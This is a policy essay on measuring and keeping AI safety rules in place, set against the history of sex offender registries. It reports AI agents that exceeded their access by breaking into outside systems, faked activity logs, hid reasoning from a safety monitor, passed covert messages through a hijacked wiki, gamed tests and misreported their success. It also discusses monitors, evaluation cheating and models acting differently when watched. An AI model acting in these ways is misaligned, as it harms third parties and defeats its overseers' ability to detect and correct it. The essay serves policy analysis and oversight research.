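Public disclosure and debate have also been useful so far. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published its framework and a safety report on the model. Arnold and Llerena note that after the Hugging Face break-in, experts outside government publicly analysed the known facts, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors asked many of the best questions.

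The registry finding is uncertain, and nobody has tested the idea for AI. The AI Office could start testing it by comparing the confidential reports it receives with what the same companies publish about those models. If the confidential reports are no franker, the case for secrecy is much weaker.

### The case for starting with disclosure

Defenders of SB 53 present it as a starting point and do not claim that publishing documents makes a model safe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A transparency rule gives legislators something to learn from in the meantime. The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says stronger verification should follow. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier*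 (AEI, 2026) similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Congress waited twelve years to order an assessment of the sex offender laws, but SB 53 requires yearly reviews from the start. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and the Office of Emergency Services must begin reporting annually on the incidents it has reviewed. But if the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify as an incident, the incident reports may contain very little.

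SB 53 also replaced stronger proposals. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. A draft of SB 53 included annual audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not. Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Still, legislators in 2025 were choosing between a weak law the governor would sign and a stronger one he might veto.

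California did start on a second step within a year. OpenAI asked the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and in September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to draft stronger measures. SB 53 may have sped up the response, because the state already had a responsible agency and legal definitions to amend. But the push came from a break-in that Hugging Face and OpenAI themselves disclosed, not from any company's filing under the law.

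Some of the people defending this approach also helped design it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author of *Trust but Verify*, worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models first set out the approach. He now works at Anthropic. These ties are a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, though they don't make the argument wrong.

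### Outside testing and power to act on a report

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the developer test the models. Outside researchers carried out several investigations of the 2026 incidents, but they needed the companies' permission. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave access to METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks. Mission Local reported that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Their report was valuable, but they had agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, which a regulator would ask about first.

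Local Law 144 shows that requiring an audit isn't enough either. Employers decide whether they need an audit and hire the auditor, and the city rarely checked. To avoid the same result, an AI testing law would have to specify who chooses the testers, what access they get, and who receives their findings before the developer can edit them.

California's SB 813 provides for official recognition of AI auditors, and a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a mandatory register of them from 2029. Moses points out that neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. There may also be too few people who can do the work. News From The States (October 2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, describes California's lawmakers as still learning what evaluators do and what can go wrong.

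On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations that would fill most of the gaps in the table above. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies instead of letting developers decide how strict to be. Outside testers would check models during training, development and release. Companies would report more kinds of incident, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Legislators would have to pass most of these proposals.

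Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar plan for federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It combines mandatory risk assessments with outside testing, and would place evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

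Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable because large developers can afford testing that would cripple a small competitor, and companies tend to propose rules they can already meet. Legislators can partly address this by exempting smaller firms, as SB 53 does with its $500 million threshold. They would also have to keep companies from choosing or paying their own evaluators.

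Evaluators inside a laboratory would see unreleased models and failed tests, which published reports can leave out. But people who work in a company every day may come to share its view of what is normal. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one power plant. AI inspectors would need a similar limit, and a way to report to the government without the company's approval.

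Even a well-informed official may hesitate to block training, because the company will complain at once about the cost and nobody will ever see the accident that the order prevented. Amodei's waiting period partly avoids this problem because the delay would apply automatically, so no official would have to decide that a particular model is dangerous. It would give evaluators time to test the model, but they would need full access to it during those weeks, and someone would need the power to extend the wait if the evaluators found any problems.

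## Why the effect of AI safety rules is hard to measure

Anyone who evaluates an AI safety law will have much less data than researchers had on sex offender registries. Those researchers could compare fifty states, where the laws began on different dates, and use records of hundreds of thousands of sex offences. After thirty years, they still can't say whether the laws cut reoffending by a tenth, raise it by a tenth or do nothing.

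### The same companies under every law

Prescott and Rockoff could compare Michigan with Massachusetts because a registry law covers the people who live in one state. An AI law covers a company that sells the same model everywhere. AEI counts three states with laws on frontier AI (California, New York and Illinois), but people in the other 47 use the same models, so they can't serve as a comparison group. The laws' staggered start, which looks a little like that of the registries, doesn't help much because New York's law will mostly reach developers that have been subject to California's since January 2026.

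SB 53 largely codified safety commitments that companies had already made. If those commitments made models safer, much of the benefit came before 2026, and comparing the years before and after the law took effect would not measure it.

AI models also change too fast for a simple before-and-after comparison. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests kept by the security startup Gray Swan, lists five new models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A study of SB 53 that compared 2025 with 2026 would compare systems with different abilities, and the law would be only one of many things that had changed.

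### Ten quiet years

The worst harms from AI have not happened, so there are no cases to count. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without a rule, and the rule halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, without the rule and $0.995^{10}$, or about 95%, with it.

| What is true | Yearly chance | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
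| The rule does nothing | 1% | 90.4% |
| The rule halves the danger | 0.5% | 95.1% |
| There was never any danger | 0% | 100% |

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of what happened if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if another is true. Here it is 95.1/90.4, or about 1.05. After a decade without a catastrophe, someone who thought the rule equally likely to work or do nothing should raise their probability that it works from 50% to about 51%. Reaching a ratio of 20, which is still only fairly strong evidence, would take about 600 years without a catastrophe. A decade without one is also slightly more likely if there was never any danger than under either of the other explanations, so people who opposed the rule can cite it too.

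A catastrophe would not show whether the rule works either. A working rule makes a catastrophe half as likely in any one year as a useless one does, so if one happened, the same person should lower their confidence that the rule works from 50% to 33%, but most people would take it as proof that the rule had failed.

If the danger were greater, the record would be more informative, but not by much. If a rule cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 10% to 5%, the probability of ten years without one would rise from 35% to 60%, so such a record would be only 1.7 times as likely with the rule as without it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen 39%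 of the time.

### Counting incidents

Evaluators therefore need *proxy measures*, countable things such as near misses that stand in for the rare harm. Incident reports are the obvious choice, but their number depends heavily on how hard people look, as events in the summer of 2026 showed.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Staff reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*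 (2026). Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It reported in September that it had then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The public count of such incidents at Anthropic was zero on 22 July, three on 30 July and four in September, although all four had happened by 22 July. A chart of disclosures would make the incidents appear to start in late July, when Anthropic began searching.

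Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers studied the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. They restarted the model from various points in the run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did until that evidence was unambiguous. A regulator who sorted incidents by cause would have recorded this one as an operational failure in July and as misalignment in September.

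Models may also make some incidents hard to find. Mission Local reports, citing METR, that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their activity logs. Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. If the most worrying behaviour is the hardest to detect, the number of recorded incidents could fall even as the danger grows.

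Other industries have dealt with part of this problem by estimating how much they miss. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator's database. At least ten other systems add reports to the main one. When sources overlap like this, researchers can estimate what all of them missed. Suppose a developer lists 20 incidents and outside researchers list 10, 5 of which are also on the developer's list. The developer seems to catch about half, so the true total is about 40. It would be higher if both lists tended to miss the same hard-to-notice incidents. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI incidents.

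Public collections of complaints about AI don't show whether safety rules work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints about AI agents from websites such as GitHub and describes them as reports, "not verified events". About 79% involved negligible or minor harm. The number of complaints would rise if more people used agents, even if the agents behaved better.

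The rate of some AI misbehaviour can be measured. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. About 2,300 sessions before a rule and 2,300 after it would usually be enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which is far fewer than a study of sexual reoffending needs. But the sessions come from a public dataset and one research organisation's traffic, and a false claim about a software test is very different from a catastrophe.

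### Testing the models

Evaluators can also test AI models directly, including models released before a law took effect. If developers keep those models available, evaluators can measure the baseline even after the law is in force. Researchers who study sex offender registries cannot do the same, because they cannot observe what would have happened in the 1990s without Megan's Law.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, is the broadest public attempt so far. One of its 17 benchmarks measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to complete its task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Some of the scores below come from the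 news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
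| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Three of these models come from Google, and their rates range from 8% to 63%. A state law is unlikely to explain such a gap within one company. With this much variation between models, the average for any year depends heavily on which models it includes, so even a large effect of a rule could go undetected.

These numbers matter for safety rules only if cheating on small tasks predicts misconduct on large ones. Gray Swan thinks it does, according to the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Research that Anthropic published in August, cited by InternetUA, gives this some support. In it, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But nobody has checked whether a model's score on the tracker predicts how often it causes incidents, and there are too few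 known incidents to check yet.

A more basic difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. They might have stopped if it had been real, in which case the 30% overstates the danger. Or they might have come to believe that the real internet was simulated, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, so it may be less candid with an evaluator than when unobserved.

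Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and couldn't be solved within the rules. It now has such a test, but developers add tests like this one after an incident, so the scores will best cover the kinds of failure that have already happened.

Tests of what a model can do have a similar weakness, because models can cheat on them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. All five models in one set of cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that steals the answer may lack the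 skill it appears to have. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that the problem may grow as models get better at finding new ways to cheat. Misleading results matter for the law because safety frameworks use capability tests to decide when stricter safeguards apply.

### Counting compliance

The easiest thing to measure is whether companies completed the required paperwork. Compliance will probably be high from the start, because the largest developers were publishing frameworks before any law required it, so this measure has little room to show improvement. Like the federal list of states that meet the Adam Walsh standards, it also doesn't measure whether the law prevents harm.

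Even compliance with the rules is hard to check. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify that a company follows its safety framework, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Official figures can therefore understate violations. Under New York City's law on hiring software, state auditors found many more problems than city staff had found at the same companies.

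Supporters sometimes cite weaker signs than these. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, reasonably said a month after it took effect that it was too soon to judge the law. But he also said that opposition from companies like OpenAI showed the law was "actually doing something", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. Companies oppose costly rules whether or not the rules work. Wiener's reasoning would also imply that the law was doing nothing by August 2026, when OpenAI was asking California to strengthen it.

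### What a duty to report has added so far

One can at least ask whether officials or the public learned anything in 2026 because a law required its disclosure. The table covers the main incidents.

| Incident | Who noticed it first | How the public learned | Report under a legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | California: not required |
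| Claude models break into outside systems during tests | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic | California: not required |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Outside researchers | Researchers, then OpenAI | EU: filed, date not public |

Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover the cases that came to light after the Hugging Face break-in, including one at Meta. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

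The European case is the only one in the table with a legal filing. OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written roughly 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to each other. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after outside researchers had found it. The European Commission later said it had received an incident report but would not say when, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Without the date, we cannot tell whether the report arrived before the researchers published, giving officials a head start, or afterwards, in which case the reporting duty only added paperwork.

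Judging by what is public, the legal duties added almost no information in 2026. Companies disclosed much more voluntarily. Anthropic published a full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to give METR access to other transcripts and to employees. But voluntary disclosure depends on luck and goodwill. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed, and OpenAI disclosed after its victim had gone public. Casper and colleagues recall that Microsoft never published a report on its Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

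Under a stricter reporting rule, the Claude incidents would still have gone unreported for months if the deadline ran from discovery. California gives companies 15 days from discovery to report an incident, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), but Anthropic had not discovered the break-ins. One of the four went unnoticed in its records for about seven months. Companies also need a duty to search their logs, because otherwise they can avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them.

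### How much evidence should come before a rule

If nobody can measure the effect of AI rules well, legislators have to decide how much evidence to demand before passing one. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks it addresses should meet a "high evidentiary standard". They proposed four steps:

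- a classification of the ways in which AI could cause harm
- research on the *marginal risk* of each, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people could do without it
- a classification of possible policies
- a plan that matches policies to circumstances

Casper and colleagues replied that requiring strong evidence before acting can prevent people from collecting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and there is no data on unprecedented harms. They also point to tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which called for more research to delay regulation. They note that the article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to AI companies. Those ties are a reason to read its argument carefully, but they don't show that the argument is wrong.

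Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. *Process* rules govern how developers do their work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues argue that ignorance about AI risks is a reason to pass process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence.

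The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Bommasani also worked on the report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which led to SB 53. The law firm Fisher Phillips says the report favours policies that generate new evidence through transparency, testing, audits and incident reporting. The two sides still disagree mainly about how to resolve the evidence dilemma when the rule is substantive, such as a power to block training.

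Sex offender registries are a useful test for both positions. In the 1990s, a high evidentiary standard might have exposed the baseless claim that up to 80% of untreated sex offenders reoffend. It would also have raised the question of marginal risk, since so few sex crimes involve people with an earlier conviction. But the standard that Bommasani and colleagues propose concerns whether a risk is real. Sexual violence against children is real, so a legislator could easily have met that standard and still passed a law that doesn't reduce it. Legislators also need evidence that the rule itself works.

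The history of registration is also a problem for Casper and colleagues' argument. Registration began as something like a process rule, a list to give the police information. It did produce evidence, because states started at different times, which made most of the research possible. But legislators ignored the results, turned the list into a public website and added restrictions on where people may live.

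The political situation also differs in a way that supports the argument of Casper and colleagues. Powerful people can use demands for more evidence to delay rules that would apply to them. Registered people had no such power, so nobody delayed the laws, and the mistakes were mostly in doing too much. AI companies have money, lawyers and most of the data, so too little regulation is at least as likely as too much. Reporting near misses to officials also harms a company far less than public exposure harms a person. I would therefore accept weak evidence for a reporting duty if the law includes an evaluation from the start, but I would want more evidence for a rule that is expensive and hard to undo.

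### A plan for evaluating a reporting duty

Suppose a state requires large developers to report every case in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to a system outside the company, whether or not it causes harm. Researchers would have to design an evaluation of this rule before it takes effect.

Wei and Heim distinguish two goals for incident reporting, learning from mistakes and holding companies to account. They note that one system rarely achieves both, because companies that expect fines report less. This plan tests learning, so the state would punish a failure to report but not the incident itself. The declared purpose of reporting under SB 53 is to keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A good main outcome is therefore the share of break-ins that the developer finds and reports within 15 days of the break-in, rather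 than within 15 days of someone noticing it. The number of reports should not be an outcome, because it could rise for good or bad reasons.

Real break-ins are too rare to measure the share that a company detects, but evaluators can plant fake ones. Anthropic's researchers already edit transcripts of real incidents for their experiments. Independent auditors could insert similarly edited transcripts into a developer's logs and count how many the company finds. Officials would hold a sealed list of the planted cases so that they could discard them. New York's state auditors used a similar method when they filed test complaints about hiring software.

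To set a baseline, the auditors would start planting transcripts six months before the duty begins. Developers would also have to keep all logs from the previous year, and the auditors would use the same software to search the old and new logs for real incidents. Otherwise, better software would find more incidents in the new logs, and behaviour would seem to have worsened. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts suggests that the work is feasible.

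Staggering the start of a safety duty across companies gives weak evidence when there are few of them. If six developers were split at random into three that start early and three that start late, there would be only 20 possible splits. Even if the duty had no effect, every early starter would do better than every late one by chance one time in twenty. It is better to stagger the duty within each company by the kind of work its agents do, such as cybersecurity tests, internal research, coding products and consumer products. Each developer would bring one kind of work under the duty every six months, in random order. All developers would have to report actual harm from the first day. With eight developers and four kinds of work, that gives 32 combinations.

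If the auditors planted ten transcripts in each combination every six months, they would have 320 per period. If every transcript were independent, about 90 in each group would be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 30% from one of 50%. Transcripts from one company resemble each other, so the evaluators would need more than that, but 320 per period leaves a margin for this. The main weakness is spillover. A company that improves its search in one area will probably use the improvement in others, which would make the duty look less effective than it is.

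California's current plan would not give researchers the data for such a study. The Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. These limits are sensible for a public document, but researchers need the individual records. The state could give approved researchers access under a duty of confidentiality, with funding that doesn't come from the developers. METR's agreement with Anthropic, which covers confidential material and lets employees speak freely, could serve as a model, but Anthropic signed it voluntarily, and a statute would have to require such agreements.

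**What counts as failure.** A duty that uncovers more incidents may still teach nobody anything. The evaluators would therefore also record whether incidents keep happening for reasons that another developer has already reported, such as a test environment with an open internet connection. After two years the duty would have failed if either of these were true:

- Developers found planted break-ins at a rate less than 15 percentage points higher in work under the duty than in work not yet under it.
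- No developer had changed its practice because of a report from another.

The 15-point figure is a judgement, and legislators may prefer another. They should choose the figure before the first transcript is logged, because once the results are known every side will have a reason to change it.

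## Whether AI safety rules become hard to repeal

So far, governments have found AI rules easy to undo. Between January 2025 and December 2026, President Trump revoked the main federal order on AI safety, Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, and the European Union postponed the strictest part of its AI Act. By contrast, within five years of the first federal law on sex offender registries, every state had adopted both registration and notification.

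### Revoked, vetoed, delayed and replaced

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can revoke an executive order without a vote in Congress.

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, writing that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires less of developers.

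Colorado's law is the clearest example of a rule shrinking. In May 2024 the state passed a broad act against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required companies to assess the systems for bias and manage the risk. The governor, Jared Polis, signed it with reservations, and in August 2025 the legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026. Then Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that starts in January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

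Under the new act, companies must tell people when software will influence an important decision about them. Anyone who is turned down can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request a human review. Individuals can't sue, and until 2030 most companies get 60 days to fix a violation, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its results. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the new act removes "many important safety and testing requirements". EPIC's description is more accurate, because the old act required companies to look for bias, while the new one mostly relies on rejected applicants to notice a problem. Auditors found the same weakness in New York City's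 hiring law.

The European Union amended its AI Act in 2026, delaying the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

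The same amendment tightened the law in one area by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. So legislators who were easing the burden on business still voted for a stricter rule where the victims were easy to picture.

These cases don't show that every AI safety law is fragile. The EU did not postpone its rules for the most advanced models, and no state has repealed a law on catastrophic risk, though New York narrowed the RAISE Act before it took effect. The measures that governments cut back most were an executive order and a law on discrimination.

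### Attempts to override the states

Congress could remove all the state laws at once through *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed.

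Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as already partly preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state AI laws.

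Despite the order, states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Illinois passed its law with nearly unanimous support. Threatening to withhold money also worked poorly with sex offender registries, where most states gave up part of a federal grant rather than meet the Adam Walsh standards.

Bills in Congress have meanwhile become more favourable to the states. A June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the sponsors introduced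 the draft's section on frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). That bill would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

On 19 November Trahan proposed to change this to "floor preemption", under which a state could keep any law more protective than the federal one. She said in a release carried by Targeted News Service that the full text would follow. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, which improves her chances. With a ceiling, Congress could replace the Illinois audit requirement with a weaker rule, so companies would have to win only in Congress, whereas a floor would require them to win in every state as well.

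### Why companies can resist and registrants can't

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety law is worth $1 a year to each of 40 million Californians and costs each of five companies $4 million a year. The law is worth $40 million a year and costs $20 million, so the state should keep it. But each company has reason to spend up to $4 million a year to get it repealed, and no resident will hire a lobbyist to protect a $1 benefit.

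Registries also place heavy burdens on a small group, but they did not meet the fierce resistance that Olson's argument alone would predict, because registered people have little money, few allies and good reason to stay out of sight. AI developers, by contrast, have law firms, trade associations and access to governors.

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, adds that a rule against future dangers imposes paperwork now, while its benefits come later and may go unnoticed. He also warned that the coalition that fought SB 1047 would assemble faster next time, because its members knew each other and knew which arguments worked.

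Colorado's experience supports his view. Businesses got a delay and then a lighter law, and in October 2026 they asked for more time again. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* describes technology companies, banks and others pressing the attorney general. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that no duty should start until at least twelve months after the state publishes its final rules. The request is reasonable, since companies would otherwise see the final text only shortly before they had to obey it. The attorney general has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Starting the law on time with little enforcement may be politically easier than delaying it again, but it can also make the law symbolic.

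People in the AI industry sometimes fund opposing sides of the debate over regulation, whereas registered people had no such fund on either side. In 2025 investors and an OpenAI co-founder helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws, and in early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on the Trump administration's AI plan, predicted the opposite of what has happened. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written while SB 1047 was pending, he imagined an agency set up to prevent AI catastrophes that never come, leaving its staff in need of something to do. Teachers' unions, worried about AI tutors, ask legislators to have the agency look into the models behind them. The agency finds a reason to investigate, and legislators reward it with more staff and wider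 powers. Ball argues that a law can grow step by step when established groups find it useful, whatever its drafters intended.

Registries did grow step by step, so the argument is worth taking seriously. The evidence from AI is mixed. The agencies Ball worried about barely exist, and California's Office of Emergency Services has interpreted its powers narrowly. But within a year of SB 53, the state was drafting minimum standards for all AI companies, not only the largest. What Ball describes could still happen once an agency has a budget and staff.

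### Named victims and chatbots

Parents campaigned for the registry laws after crimes against their children. Laws on children and chatbots began the same way. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT. Their parents sued the companies and testified to the US Senate.

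In October 2025 California passed SB 243, which covers "companion" chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to a machine and, every three hours, remind them to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Colorado passed its own chatbot act in 2026, and a growing number of states, both Democratic-led and Republican-led, have limited how chatbots deal with children.

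AI laws that protect children are already harder to override than other AI rules. The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws failed in the Senate in 2025 partly because Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, withdrew from a compromise that she thought would still block laws protecting children. Since then, the people trying to override state laws have avoided these ones. The White House said that it would not target them, and the FRONTIER Act exempts them. A legislator who proposed to repeal SB 243 would have to explain it to the parents, much as one would when proposing to repeal a law named after a murdered child.

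Legislators had little evidence that the reminders the chatbot laws require every three hours prevent harm. As with registries, the requirement may well stay in force for decades even if it doesn't work. But it would be much easier to test than a registry. A company could randomly assign users to different reminder intervals and compare how long they stay online at night or how often they turn to a person for help. Suicide itself is too rare for such a trial to measure.

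Public grief does not always lead to the strictest law proposed. In the same month that he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. He said the bill might amount to a ban on chatbots for teenagers. Technology companies had lobbied against it, and they have an influence over governors that people on registries have never had.

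Catastrophic AI risks have no identifiable victims yet. The Hugging Face break-in was alarming, but nobody died. It led California to propose stronger rules and Congress to hold more discussions, but it had not produced a new federal law by early December 2026. A disaster with identifiable victims would probably lead to one within months, and legislators would then be writing rules under conditions that make it hard to design them well.

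### Fear, auditors and large companies

Public fear of AI is high but has not been enough to push recent bills through the House. Half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached the floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Fear of sex offenders led to laws because opposing those laws was politically dangerous and nobody powerful objected. Legislators who do nothing about AI, however, can say they are protecting American companies against China.

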